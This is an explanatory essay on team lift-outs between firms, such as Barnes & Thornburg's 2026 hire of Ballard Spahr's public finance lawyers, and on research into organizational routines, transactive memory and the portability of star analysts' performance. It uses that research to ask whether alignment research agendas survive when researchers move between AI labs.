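# Team lift-outs, the transfer of organizational routines, and what they imply for alignment research

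## What a team lift-out is and why researchers study it

In a lift-out, a company hires a working team from another firm as a unit, without buying the firm. Lift-outs are common in law, banking, consulting and advertising, where firms mainly sell the skills of their employees, who can resign. Management researchers study them because they help show whether an organization's abilities lie in individual employees, in the firm around them, or in the way particular colleagues work together. The same question comes up in AI safety research, where a few companies compete for the same researchers and sometimes hire them in groups.

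On 19 February 2026 Barnes & Thornburg, an Indianapolis law firm, announced that it was hiring 35 lawyers from Ballard Spahr, a Philadelphia firm with more than 750 lawyers. The group works in public finance and infrastructure, handling the bonds that cities, school districts and other public bodies sell to borrow money, and the projects that money funds. Twenty-five joined as partners. Including business staff, nearly 50 people moved, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *BT Adds National Top-Tier 35-Lawyer Public Finance And Infrastructure Teams* (2026), and the lawyers joined ten offices, three of them new. Bloomberg Law's *Barnes & Thornburg Scoops 35 Ballard Public Finance Lawyers* (2026) describes the move as one of the largest group moves between law firms in recent history.

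The receiving firm (the employer that a person or team joins) already had 21 public finance lawyers, so the 35 arrivals brought the practice to 56. Valarie Allen, who led the incoming group, became a vice chair of the department alongside Kimberly Blanchet, a partner from the existing practice. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Barnes & Thornburg adds 35 attorneys, doubles roster of public finance team*, Peter Michaud, chair of the source firm (the employer that a person or team leaves), said that the group thought its practice would fit better elsewhere and that the firm agreed. Tracey Read (2026), in *Barnes & Thornburg Head On Firm's Nonmerger Growth Motto*, described the 35 as all of Ballard Spahr's public finance lawyers, but four more followed later, and Barnes & Thornburg presented them as a continuation of the same hire.

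Rick Hall, who chairs the receiving department, has since said that the combined team has 57 lawyers. That is three fewer than the sum of 21 and 39, so either a few people have left or the counts cover different people. In an interview for The Indiana Lawyer's *Barnes & Thornburg LLP's expanded finance, government team gives firm more breadth*, Hall also said that the integration had gone quickly and smoothly, but he had helped make the hire and was speaking in the same year. It takes more time, and data from outside the firm, to find out whether the newcomers still work together as they used to and whether their clients get work of the same quality.

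Lift-outs are common among law firms. Law360 Pulse counted more than 130 teams of lawyers that changed US firms in 2025 (*Group Lateral Hires Fueled Office Expansion In 2025*). Groysberg and Abrahams concluded from more than 40 lift-outs that the attraction is speed. The members already know and trust one another, so they can start work while a newly assembled team would still be settling who does what.

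Researchers have employment records, which show who worked where and when, but they seldom know which hires an employer planned as a team. Many studies therefore measure comobility, a broader category in which two or more colleagues leave one employer and join the same next employer at about the same time. Every lift-out produces comobility, but two friends who are hired separately after answering the same advertisement also count as comobile. *Bad girls go everywhere but not together*, a study of who moves with whom after a company's sudden collapse, cites a population study in which 10 to 11% of all job changes involved more than one person. Such figures depend on what "about the same time" means. Four of the Ballard Spahr partners started days or weeks after the announcement, and the four later recruits came after that, so a study that counted only moves made close together would miss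 some of them.

### Other ways for people to change firms

The most common alternative to a lift-out is the solo hire. In July 2026 William Savitt, co-head of litigation at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, left for Gibson Dunn, one of several such moves described in Hindustan Times' *Big law is being shaken up—and not by AI*. Lawyers move often, alone and in groups, partly because the American Bar Association prevents non-compete agreements, so a lawyer can leave on Friday and serve the same clients from a rival firm on Monday. Decipher Investigative Intelligence, a research firm, estimates that more than 60% of lateral hires (experienced lawyers recruited from another firm) fail to bring in the business they promise. That estimate concerns revenue, which can fall short because clients stay with the old firm or because the lawyer's skills do not transfer to the new one. Studies of portability,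 the degree to which people maintain their performance when they change employers, have to separate these two causes.

An acquisition brings the whole firm, including its contracts, name, offices, files, software, and employees who would never have applied to the buyer. In a lift-out, each person has to resign and accept an offer, and the source firm keeps what it owns. Read reported that Barnes & Thornburg has preferred hiring to mergers. Its people use the words loosely, and Blanchet called the Ballard Spahr move an "acquisition" in her interview, but Barnes & Thornburg did not buy another firm.

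In a spin-off, the team becomes a new firm. It has no established colleagues to fit in with and no existing rules to adopt, which removes one of the main risks of a lift-out. But it has to build everything an employer would have supplied.

A series of separate hires can empty a group as thoroughly as a lift-out. Partners in Hogan Lovells' sports practice left for three firms between 2025 and April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hogan Lovells Sports Group Is Victim of Success as Rivals Pounce* (2026). Two went to Latham & Watkins, one to Simpson Thacher & Bartlett and one to Weil, Gotshal & Manges, so no rival got the whole group. Separate moves can also reunite old colleagues. *Organizations, teams, and job mobility* (2025) followed moves inside one large US organization and found that 34% of the moves between teams that lasted over time reunited people who had worked together before.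 Reunions were more likely when the people had spent longer together or had shared a smaller team. Studies that count only simultaneous moves will miss teams that reassemble this way over several years. Such teams are not lift-outs, and some of their habits may have lapsed, but they may end up with much of what a lift-out brings.

These categories are harder to tell apart when a firm is failing. In September 2026 six merger partners, including the head of Weil's corporate department, left Weil for Cravath, Swaine & Moore (Coe, 2026, *Cravath Makes Historic Group Hire In Weil M&A Addition*). If the junior lawyers who draft for those six stayed at Weil, part of the working team stayed too. In November the partners voted to dissolve the firm (Moritz-Rabson, 2026, *Weil Partners Vote To Dissolve Firm*), and 120 of its private funds lawyers, including 23 partners, were on their way to Gibson Dunn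 (Keckley, 2026, *Gibson Dunn Gains 120 Funds Lawyers From Weil*). Researchers value such collapses because people who would otherwise have stayed have to move as well. In ordinary times, the teams that leave together may be the most confident ones or the ones with the best offers, which could explain their later success.

### What people carry with them

An organizational routine is a repeated, learned pattern of action that involves several people. Michigan State University's *Organizational Routines*, a site for researchers, uses Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland's 2003 definition of routines as "repetitive, recognizable patterns of interdependent action". The important word is "interdependent". When one nursing shift hands a ward over to the next, the outgoing nurse leaves some things out because she knows the incoming nurse will check them anyway. The handover works only if both nurses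 do their parts. Organizations also have higher-order routines for choosing and coordinating this kind of daily work.

A routine depends on both codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is recorded in papers, code, data or manuals that others can use without its authors, as with a recipe. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot fully write down, such as a baker's feel for when dough has been kneaded enough. The line between them can shift, since a patient baker with a thermometer can write some of that feel down. A receiving firm can use published knowledge without hiring its authors, but unpublished files usually belong to the source firm, which can forbid their use. To get tacit knowledge, a firm generally has to hire the people who have it or work alongside them.

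The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter made routines central to the theory of the firm in a 1982 book. They thought of routines as an organization's memory. AcaWiki's summary of the book, *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, repeats the phrase that firms "remember by doing" and says that routines ultimately reside in the knowledge of individuals. Research on lift-outs depends on the idea that moving those individuals together can matter, because each may know a part that is of little use without the others' parts, as with the two nurses. Researchers in Routine Dynamics, the field that *What Is Routine Dynamics?* (2021) introduces, study how patterns of action arise, reproduce and change, and many of them no longer think of a routine as a thing. On that view, a team that moves has to perform its routines again in the new place, and they may come out differently.

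Economists use the term human capital for the skills and knowledge that make a worker productive, and they classify it by where it is useful. A surgeon's knowledge of anatomy is general human capital, which is about as useful at any hospital. Her knowledge of how her own hospital books its operating rooms, and whom to call when a bed is short, is firm-specific human capital, which she can't use once she leaves. Team-specific human capital is the part of her productivity that depends on working with particular colleagues. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) describes a surgeon who has arranged for two dedicated teams in adjoining operating rooms, with nurses who have worked alongside him for 18 years, while most surgeons work with changing teams. He says that few of the methods he pioneered would be practical without that familiarity. This is his own account,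 and using a single brand of artificial knee presumably saves him time too.

The three kinds suggest a way to measure the team-specific part, which nobody can observe directly. As a simplification, a person's performance can be treated as the sum of a general part (G), a firm-specific part (F) and a team-specific part (T). Someone who moves alone keeps G, while someone who moves with the whole team keeps G + T. Both lose F, so the difference between their performance after the move is T. This works only if the two movers were alike to begin with and their new employers treat them alike. Much of the argument over the evidence is about that condition.

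*Hiring Molecules, Not Atoms* makes this kind of comparison for wages, among all nongovernmental workers in Denmark. People who moved jointly earned 5.5% more than people who moved independently. The gap remained when the researchers strictly matched similar workers, and when they used fixed effects to remove lasting differences between workers or between firms. It was larger for co-movers whose skills were related but not identical. That fits team-specific capital well, since two people with the same skill need each other less. But a wage reflects what an employer expects from people, which may be more than they deliver. Two people who negotiate together may also get better terms because the employer stands to lose both.

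### Alignment research and its agendas

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Some of it happens at universities and non-profit groups, and a good deal happens at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An alignment agenda is a sustained programme of this research with its own questions, methods and standards of evidence. Researchers on one agenda, for example, study a model's internal calculations to work out how it arrives at its answers. They need some shared sense of how much of a model's behaviour an explanation has to cover before they believe it. Some of that is in their papers, and the rest may come from knowing which objections a particular colleague will raise. When the researchers move, their agenda survives at a lab if work continues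 there on the same questions with recognisably the same methods. It may survive at the lab they left, the one they joined, both or neither.

### The claim in three steps

A firm that pays for a whole team, when it could have hired the best member of it, is betting on a claim with three steps:

1. Some routines exist only between people.
2. Moving the people together preserves those routines.
3. The receiving firm can then use them.

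The bet can fail at any of these points. First, the team's good results may have come from one or two gifted members, its written materials, or the source firm's name and equipment. In that case, the team had no shared routine worth paying for. In alignment research, this would mean that a lab could take up a rival's agenda by reading its papers and hiring at most one good person.

Even if a team has real routines, they may not survive the move, because some of them involve people outside the team. Hall said that public finance lawyers need other departments, such as real estate and bankruptcy, to complete their transactions. Blanchet said that the Ballard Spahr group had likewise passed work to other departments at its old firm. Those departments did not move, so even a practice that leaves nearly whole has to work out some new routines with people it doesn't know.

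A team may also arrive in working order at a firm that cannot make use of it. Managers may spread its members across other projects, impose the house procedures on them, or leave the team so isolated that nobody else learns from it. Barnes & Thornburg already had 21 lawyers with their own way of handling a bond issue when the 35 newcomers arrived. The firm adds a practice even if both groups keep their own methods, but spreading the newcomers' routine to the 21 is much harder. Comparisons between solo and group movers are mainly evidence about the first two steps, because a team's members can keep doing well while the rest of the firm works exactly as before.

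## How a team holds routines that no member holds alone

The idea that some routines exist only between people comes mostly from Nelson and Winter's 1982 book. They wanted to explain why firms in the same industry keep doing things differently. Standard economic theory, in which each firm picks the best option from a list, did little to explain this. Nelson and Winter started instead from what a skilled person does. In the book's chapter *Skills*, they define a skill as "a capability for a smooth sequence of coordinated behavior" that usually works in its normal setting.

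One of Nelson and Winter's examples is a touch-typist who types "through" without thinking but has to slow down for "hguorht". She knows where every letter is in both cases. Practice has taught her a sequence in which each stroke sets off the next, and she makes most of the small choices without noticing them. Much of such skill is also tacit. A student can memorize a short paragraph on how to land an aeroplane and still be unable to land one. But Nelson and Winter add that controllers have occasionally talked untrained people down by radio in an emergency. How much of a skill stays tacit therefore depends partly on how badly somebody needs the explanation.

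A routine is to a firm what a skill is to a person, except that the steps are divided among several people. Suppose a newspaper reporter always puts the least important facts at the end of a story, and her editor cuts from the bottom when space runs short, without asking her what can go. Each works this way because they know the other's habit. If the editor worked with a reporter who saved her best fact for the last line, the same cut would ruin the story, even though both of them are good at their jobs.

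This is what Nelson and Winter meant when they wrote that firms remember by doing. The editor and the reporter maintain their arrangement by using it every evening, and probably neither has written it down. Like the nurses at a shift handover, each remembers only one part. Nelson and Winter thought that reducing a firm's memory to its members' separate memories leaves out the shared experience that links them. A firm can lose those links even if everyone involved is still working somewhere.

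Nelson and Winter say that what remains of a rusty skill usually helps a person relearn it more than a handbook does. If the same is true of routines, colleagues who reunite at a new employer after several years apart should have a head start over strangers with good documentation. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, list the movement of personnel among the ways routines spread. They do not treat a routine as belonging to the people who perform it at any one time, since newcomers can learn their parts from those who remain. So a routine may continue at the source firm after some of its performers have taken it elsewhere.

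The newspaper example describes an operating routine, which is one for doing day-to-day work. The same newspaper's morning meeting, where people decide which stories to pursue, is a higher-order routine. The people in it have learned whose enthusiasm to discount, how much evidence a risky story needs and who can overrule whom. A newspaper with only operating routines could keep producing the same kind of paper for the same readers, but it would struggle to start a new section. Higher-order routines are also harder to observe, because they run less often and the effects of a bad choice may take months to show.

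People in a firm also want different things. The reporter wants more space, and the editor wants to finish on time. After enough arguments they settle on 800 words by eight o'clock. Nelson and Winter called a routine of this kind a truce. Neither side has to like it. They keep to it because they are used to it and because reopening one point may reopen several others. Felin and Foss (2004), in *Organizational Routines: A Sceptical Look*, object that Nelson and Winter assume the truce holds without explaining what motivates people to keep it. The idea is still useful for thinking about lift-outs, because a team can bring along the truces among its own members but not its truce with the old management. It has to settle budgets, credit and working hours again with people at the new firm, who have made their own bargains.

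### The card-game experiment

Nelson and Winter reasoned from individual skills to organizational routines by analogy. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, looked for a psychological basis for that analogy. They had pairs of people play a card game in a laboratory and watched for routines to form.

The game, Target the Two, uses the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. A pair wins a hand by getting the two of hearts into a marked position, the target. One player can change only the number of the card in the target, and the other can change only its colour. The players may not discuss their moves.

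Suppose the hand begins with the four of clubs in the target. The first player can replace it with the two of clubs, which the second can then swap for the two of hearts. Alternatively, the second player can start by putting in the four of hearts, which the first can replace with the two of hearts. Neither player can get the two of hearts into the target alone, and each has to guess which route the partner is taking. Egidi (1994) replicated the experiment with many pairs and, in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, stresses this division of knowledge, in which each player has to discover a personal sub-goal and fit it to the partner's.

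Cohen and Bacdayan's pairs of card players became faster and more reliable with practice. They began to repeat sequences in which one player's move triggered the other's, as one keystroke triggers the next for a typist. They sometimes used a familiar sequence when a shorter one would have won the hand. When the experimenters changed the game, pairs who had learned the old version were slow to adapt.

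Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that each player had stored part of the routine in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, such as riding a bicycle. It works fairly automatically and is hard to put into words. Declarative memory holds facts that a person can state, such as the rules of the game. A player who worked everything out from the rules could apply a new rule as soon as she heard it, but one who relies on a practised response has to stop herself first. Slowness alone is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a player may also hesitate while waiting to see whether her partner has understood the change. The speed, the repetition and the poor choices together make procedural memory more likely.

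If that is right, neither member of the pair has the whole routine. Each has a set of responses to the other's moves, so a player who leaves takes only half of it. This also suggests a risk for teams that move intact. Cohen and Bacdayan warn that people can automatically carry a routine into a situation it doesn't suit, and a new employer may well be such a situation. A team may therefore work smoothly in its first week while doing the wrong thing.

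### Knowing who knows what

The card players had to coordinate their actions, but many teams also have to coordinate what they remember. Psychologists call the way they do this transactive memory. Argote and Ren (2012) describe it as a shared system for taking in, storing and retrieving knowledge across different subjects, or more simply as knowing "who knows what". Daniel Wegner first studied it in couples. One partner might keep track of the family's birthdays and the other its insurance, and each can ask the other. Together they have access to more than either could remember alone, as long as each knows what the other keeps track of.

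Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) tested whether working groups do the same. They taught people to assemble a radio, training some in groups and others individually. A week later everyone worked in same-gender groups of three. Those who had trained together stayed with their group, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. Each group recalled the procedure and then built a radio. The groups that had trained together remembered more and built better radios.

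The experimenters also videotaped the groups at work. In this line of research, raters look for three signs of transactive memory in such tapes: members specialize in remembering different parts of the job, work together without getting in each other's way, and trust what the others say about the radio. Liang and colleagues concluded that training together helped mainly by building transactive memory. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the radios differed, because a group that builds a radio well tends to look well coordinated on tape.

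In follow-up experiments, Moreland and colleagues trained some people in groups and then reshuffled them into new groups before the test. The reshuffled groups did about as well as groups of people who had trained alone, and worse than groups that had stayed together. Training in a group therefore helped little unless people kept the same partners. If it had simply taught each person more about radios, or about working in groups generally, the reshuffled groups should have done well too. Lewis and Herndon (2011) count these experiments among a larger body of laboratory and field research that has consistently linked transactive memory with better group performance.

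Few lift-outs keep every member, so it matters what happens when some members are replaced. Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, tested this in a laboratory. They distinguished the structure of a transactive memory, meaning which member is responsible for which knowledge, from the processes members use to apply that knowledge. The remaining members tended to rely on their old group's structure even though it no longer matched the group's membership, which made their processes less efficient and hurt their performance.

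This could happen to a team assembling a radio. Anna remembers the wiring, Ben remembers where the parts go, and Carol remembers the order of the steps. Carol leaves and Dan, who is good at wiring, takes her place. Anna and Ben still rely on the third member to remember the order of the steps, but Dan doesn't know that this is now his job. His knowledge of wiring goes unused because Anna already handles it.

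Lewis and colleagues also found a fairly easy remedy. When they asked the remaining members to reflect on their collective knowledge before starting, the old structure no longer did the same harm. This suggests that a lifted-out team arriving without one of its members should go over who knows what before it starts work. The colleagues who stayed at the source firm have the same problem, because they have lost the teammates who left.

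### Familiar teams at Wipro

The radio groups did one short task in a laboratory. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, studied people doing their ordinary jobs at an Indian software services company. In a later account, Huckman and Staats name the company as Wipro, in Bangalore, and say the data covered 1,004 development projects and 11,376 employees. Personnel records showed who had worked with whom.

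They measured familiarity as the average number of times that each member of a team had worked with every other member, counting the previous three years:

familiarity = earlier collaborations, added up over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

A team's familiarity is the average number of times each pair of its members has worked together before. A team of four has six pairs, so 12 earlier collaborations give it a familiarity of 2, and 18 give it a familiarity of 3. According to Huckman and Staats, a 50% increase like this one was associated with 19% fewer software defects and 30% smaller deviations from budget.

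Individual members' experience predicted performance less well than familiarity did. Years at the firm had no consistent relationship with performance, so familiarity was not just a proxy for long service. But role experience, the number of years someone had spent in a particular role within a team, was associated with better performance, so individual skill also mattered when the researchers measured it in a way that fitted the job.

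Staats's *Unpacking Team Familiarity* used three years of projects at a large Indian software company and found that familiarity helped significantly more when people had gained it while working in the same place than when they had worked from different offices. That fits the idea that much of the useful knowledge is tacit, since it is easier to learn how a colleague works by sitting near her. The result is harder to explain if familiarity is just a sign of good employees, because a good employee should still be good after a project run from two cities. However, people who worked in the same office may differ in other ways from those who didn't.

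Huckman and Staats report that teams at Wipro generally performed worse when their members came from different backgrounds, but that teams whose members had often worked together could use this diversity to improve. This evidence suggests that a mixed team's advantage depends on its members knowing how to use one another's knowledge. Huckman and Staats's earlier study, *Fluid Tasks and Fluid Teams*, found that when the task changed partway through, projects went better if the individual members had done several kinds of work. One person can take that kind of flexibility to a new employer.

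Similar results appear in other workplaces. Clients rated the performance of audit and consulting teams 10% higher when the members knew each other well. Huckman and Staats also cite a NASA study in which tired flight crews who were used to flying together made about half as many errors as rested crews who were not. Tiredness should have put the familiar crews at a disadvantage, so the comparison probably doesn't overstate the benefit of familiarity. The same article reports that 73% of commercial aviation incidents happen on a crew's first day together, but this figure is less convincing because interpreting it requires knowing what share of all flights take place on such days.

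Huckman and Staats acknowledge that most of this evidence comes from work that is complicated but fairly standardized. They suggest that familiarity may help less with creative work or research and development, where a newcomer's fresh view could be worth more than smooth coordination. The percentages from Wipro therefore should not be applied directly to a research group. Teams can also stay together too long. In professional basketball, familiarity reduced bad passes, but the most familiar teams made more errors, perhaps because opponents had learned to predict them.

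### The individualist objection

Felin and Foss think researchers have used routines to explain too much, though they do not deny that routines exist. They say that only individuals act, and that Nelson and Winter moved from individual skill to organizational routine by metaphor, without explaining how one produces the other. Later writers used "routine" to cover habits, strategies, memories, incentives and truces, until a firm's routines were hard to tell apart from the firm. When a company succeeds, someone can always credit its capabilities in hindsight, and that explanation is hard to prove wrong.

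Critics' most serious objection to crediting routines for a team's success is selection. A promising scientist has good reason to join the best laboratory that will take her. If that laboratory then does well for ten years, an observer may credit its shared methods when the real cause is that it kept attracting people who would have done well elsewhere. A firm makes the same mistake in a lift-out if it pays extra for a team's routines when the team's success came from its members' individual ability.

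This objection combines two separate claims, one about explanation and one about causes. The first is that any account of a routine has to come down to what individuals know, want and do to one another. The second is that differences between teams come from talents the members already had. If that is true, moving people together adds nothing to moving them one at a time.

The radio experiments are strong evidence against the second claim, at least for radios. The experimenters decided who trained with whom, so the better assemblers could not seek each other out, and everyone learned the same task. In the earlier sum, the general part of performance (G) was about the same in every condition, and there was no employer to supply a firm-specific part (F). Only some groups had a team-specific part (T), and they did better. The reshuffled groups strengthen this evidence, because their members had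 received the same group training and lost most of the benefit when they lost their partners.

The card game is weaker evidence on this point. Cohen and Bacdayan showed that pairs form routines, but not that a pair beats two equally practised strangers. Felin and Foss also complain that the game's implications for firms are unclear, which is a fair criticism because the game involves only two people, who aren't allowed to speak. A later tournament with the same game helps a little. The organizers trained two groups of players, each on deals that favoured a different one of the game's two solutions. Each group tended to stick with its own solution afterwards, even when both faced the same deals. Different training had given similar people different routines, so a difference in talent isn't needed to explain the result.

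The first claim still holds. Every piece of knowledge in the radio groups was in somebody's head, including Anna's belief that Carol would remember the order of the steps. Believers in lift-outs can accept this and keep their view, because Anna's belief is only useful where Carol works. A firm deciding whom to hire needs to know whether knowledge keeps its value when its owner moves alone, and an individualist can agree that some of it does not.

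The two camps have since moved closer together. In *Organizational Routines and Capabilities* (2009), Felin and Foss criticized research for shifting its focus from individuals to collectives and from intentional to unintentional behaviour. Felin, Foss and colleagues (2012) then named individuals, social processes and structure as three components of routines. Winter and Foss also wrote a paper together, *A Hegelian Dialogue on the Micro-Foundations of Organizational Routines and Capabilities*, in which different contributors present a thesis, an antithesis and an attempt at a synthesis. This shared ground leaves room for team-specific knowledge, as long as someone can say which people hold it and how they came to hold it.

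Selection remains a problem outside the laboratory. Wipro did not assign people to teams at random. A manager who has had a good project may ask for the same people again, and then the team's familiarity partly reflects how good its members already were. The results for length of time at the firm were weak, which makes seniority an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out selection. A better test needs colleagues who are separated by something other than their own choices or their manager's, which is why economists have studied inventors whose co-inventors died. People who change employers together have usually chosen both the new job and the colleagues who move with them, as the partners in a Dutch study of accounting firms did.

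## Performance after moving alone and after moving with colleagues

Testing the claim behind lift-outs on real job changes requires predictions of how each kind of move should affect a person's performance. The earlier sum of a general part (G), a firm-specific part (F) and a team-specific part (T) gives usable predictions if it also accounts for what the new employer supplies. Some of F is help that a firm gives everyone who works there, such as a good database or a reputation that makes clients return calls. The rest is the employee's own knowledge of how to use that help. A mover benefits from the new firm's reputation on her first day, but she may need a year or two to learn whom to ask for what.

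In an example with invented numbers, an analyst's performance at her old firm is 100 points. If she joins an equally good firm, she gets 10 of 25 points of firm-specific help at once and has to gain the other 15 by learning. If she joins a better firm, she gets 25 points at once.

| Situation | G | F | T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old firm, before the move | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| Equal firm, first year, moved alone | 60 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
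| Equal firm, first year, moved with her team | 60 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| Better firm, first year, moved alone | 60 | 25 | 0 | 85 |

At the equal firm, moving with her team adds 15 points, which is exactly T. But moving alone to the better firm also brings her to 85. An employer who sees only that a lifted-out team did well therefore can't tell whether the members' familiarity with each other helped or whether they had moved to a better firm.

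The solo mover at the equal firm should recover, reaching 85 once she has learned the new firm's ways and perhaps 100 as she gets used to her new colleagues. So the sum predicts a temporary drop for moves between equal firms and a lasting one for moves to worse firms.

The parts can also depend on one another. If a team is used to an excellent database, its members' familiarity with each other may help them less at a firm that doesn't have one. T also varies with the job. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Stars Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* reports that retail brokers carry their performance to a new employer more easily than institutional salespeople, who sell to large investors such as Vanguard and Fidelity and more often work in teams.

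### Star analysts who changed banks

*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) is the best-known comparison of solo and team moves. It covers star securities analysts, who work at investment banks and advise large investors on the shares or bonds of one industry. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) describes the same research for managers. The research covered 1,052 stars at 78 US banks from 1988 through 1996, of whom 798 followed shares and 254 bonds.

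The measure of performance came from the magazine Institutional Investor, which asks money managers every year which analysts have helped them most. They score analysts on earnings estimates, stock selection, industry knowledge, written reports, accessibility and quality of service. The magazine gives more weight to the votes of larger firms and lists the top analysts in each industry as first, second, third or runner-up. Anyone listed in any of the nine years counted as a star. Fewer than 5% of American analysts were listed in 1996.

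Analysts suit this kind of study because little besides their employer changes when they move. Most live around New York and don't have to relocate. They keep covering the same industry for the same clients, since large investors consult an average of 24 reports per industry before making a decision. If anyone's performance depends mostly on skills they can use at any firm, theirs should, and 85% of the people Groysberg and colleagues interviewed on Wall Street thought an analyst's performance did not depend on the firm.

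Stars who changed employers did worse in the rankings immediately and were still doing worse five years later. The average drop was about 20%, though fewer than half (46%) did poorly in their first year.

The results also differed by destination. About a quarter of the movers left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one, and their performance fell the most. Another 57% moved between banks with similar capabilities. Their performance dipped for two years, and from the third year they did as well as stars who had stayed. The remaining 18% moved to one of the six biggest banks and showed no significant decline.

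Stars who moved with teammates also showed no significant decline in performance, in the short or long term. Groysberg and colleagues report that these teams included salespeople and traders as well as other analysts, and that the stars who brought them outperformed those who moved alone.

Most of this fits the sum well, especially the two-year dip after moves between equal firms. The exception is that stars who joined better firms did no better than before, although the sum predicts that they eventually should. The ranking may partly explain this, because an analyst already in first place cannot rise.

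Investors seem to have expected a similar pattern. When a bank announced that it had hired a star, its share price fell by an average of 0.74%, and it fell more when the star came from a more capable competitor. Some of the fall may have been due to investors' worry about the star's salary.

It is often hard to tell which part of the sum a mover has lost. One star who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information from a company that his old assistant could have obtained in under an hour. If the assistant was fast because she knew exactly what he wanted, the advantage was team-specific. If companies hurried to answer anyone who called from Merrill, the advantage was firm-specific, and bringing her along would not have helped much. *Can They Take it With Them?* (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004), an earlier version of the research, concluded that both firm-specific and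 team-specific skills were valuable. The summary of the 2008 version mentions firm-specific skills and firms' capabilities, but not team-specific skills.

### How far the team result can be trusted

A decline is statistically significant when chance alone would be unlikely to produce one so large. Chance can produce large swings in a small group, so a real decline may not be significant. Researchers usually call a result significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that solo movers fall by 20 points with a standard error of 5, and team movers fall by 12 points with a standard error of 8. The solo decline is four times its standard error and the team decline is one and a half times, so a researcher would report a significant decline only for solo movers.

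But the gap between the two groups is 8 points, with a standard error of √(5² + 8²), or about 9.4, so these data would give almost no reason to think that moving with colleagues helped. The comparison that matters is between the two groups. Groysberg and colleagues do report that team movers did better than solo movers, but how much of that gap could be due to chance depends on how many team movers there were. The same caution applies to stars who moved to better banks, the smallest of the three groups by destination.

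The rankings are also an imperfect measure of how good an analyst is. According to Institutional Investor's *The Disturbing Bias Behind the All America Research Team Vote* (2019), critics have long complained that the survey asks respondents for their favourites and doesn't try to measure forecasting accuracy. *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?* (Emery and Li, 2009) examined this ranking and a rival one from The Wall Street Journal, using data from 1993 to 2005. It found that who was ranked depended most on factors mainly related to recognition, although performance mattered in some cases. In its summary of the study, which covered 5,941 analysts, the Hong Kong university HKUST (2013) calls both rankings essentially popularity contests.

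Fang and Yasuda (2013) reached a different conclusion in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, using data from 1994 to 2009. After adjusting for risk, they found that investors who heard recommendations early earned up to 0.6% a month more by following analysts on the magazine's list than by following other analysts. The listed analysts had this advantage both before and after they were elected, which is hard to explain if the ranking measures only popularity. The ranking probably reflects both skill and visibility.

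That mixture matters for team moves. A star who joins a small bank alone loses the salespeople who called clients about her reports, so she may get fewer votes even if she forecasts as well as ever. If her salespeople come with her, they keep calling clients and she keeps getting the votes. The hiring bank does benefit, and the benefit depends on the team. But it is less than a lift-out is supposed to deliver, because it doesn't require anyone's analysis to improve.

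Around 36% of the hired stars left the new bank within three years and another 29% left in the two years after that, so the long decline may reflect several moves. In *Newcomer and Incumbent Exit After Comobility Hiring Events*, a study of American college football coaches and law firm partners from 2001 to 2018, Manroop, Brymer and Hill argue that people who move together are more likely to stay because they already have ties to one another. If that holds for analysts, solo movers would have changed jobs more often over the five years than team movers, and the disruption would partly explain their worse record.

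### Who gets to move with colleagues

Someone who plans to leave invites the colleagues she most wants to keep working with, and they join her only if they expect the move to go well. The receiving firm wants teams with a good record, and after paying for a whole team it may give them a bigger budget than it would give one person. Each of these factors makes team moves look better than they would if teams were chosen at random. Selection can also make team moves look worse, if teams tend to leave when their business is already shrinking.

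Comparing people with their own earlier performance removes some of the problem. It accounts for an analyst's talent, if that stayed constant, but not for the timing of her move. If she left because she saw that investors were about to become more interested in her industry, her ranking might have held up wherever she worked and whoever came with her.

Studying moves after an employer collapses only partly removes the problem of selection. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert failed in February 1990, all its staff needed new jobs, but Arthur Kirsch, who ran its equity business, still chose which 70 professionals came with him to County NatWest, the American securities arm of a British bank. If anything, being able to choose should have improved the group's results. Yet most of the stars left in less than two years because they couldn't rebuild their business there, and Kirsch resigned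 in December 1992. Groysberg and colleagues use the case as a warning against hiring stars, but it is at least as useful as a warning about lift-outs, because Kirsch brought a large group of former colleagues and their familiarity with each other did not make up for what the new firm lacked.

Selection is an even bigger worry in *Are Leaders Portable?* (Groysberg, McLean and Nohria, 2006), a much smaller study of 20 former General Electric executives who went on to run other companies. The study measured success by abnormal returns, meaning how much better or worse a company's shares did than expected. According to Subject Specialists (2012), a blog post by an executive search consultant, these ranged from more than 60% a year to a loss of 30% a year, after adjusting for industry, size and share price volatility.

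In *Hiring Teams as the Talent*, McKinney quotes figures showing abnormal returns of 15.7% a year for executives who brought at least three former GE people to the new company, and −16.7% for those who brought one or none. But with only 20 executives, a few cases can change the averages a lot. In a group of eight, for example, one executive at 60% instead of zero would raise the average by 7.5 points.

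Causation may also run the other way, since a chief executive whose company is thriving will find it easier to attract old colleagues. Two people from a company as large as GE may also never have worked together. They could instead share GE's way of running a business, which is closer to firm-specific knowledge that happened to be useful elsewhere. Groysberg, McLean and Nohria concluded that company-specific skills can sometimes be an asset in a new job.

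### Surgeons at more than one hospital

Another way to control for differences in talent is to compare the same person's performance at two workplaces over the same period. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, did this for heart surgeons in Pennsylvania. They used state records of every coronary bypass operation in 1994 and 1995, covering more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals. Most surgeons were contractors, but the nurses and technicians worked for a single hospital, so a surgeon who moved between hospitals worked with a different team at each.

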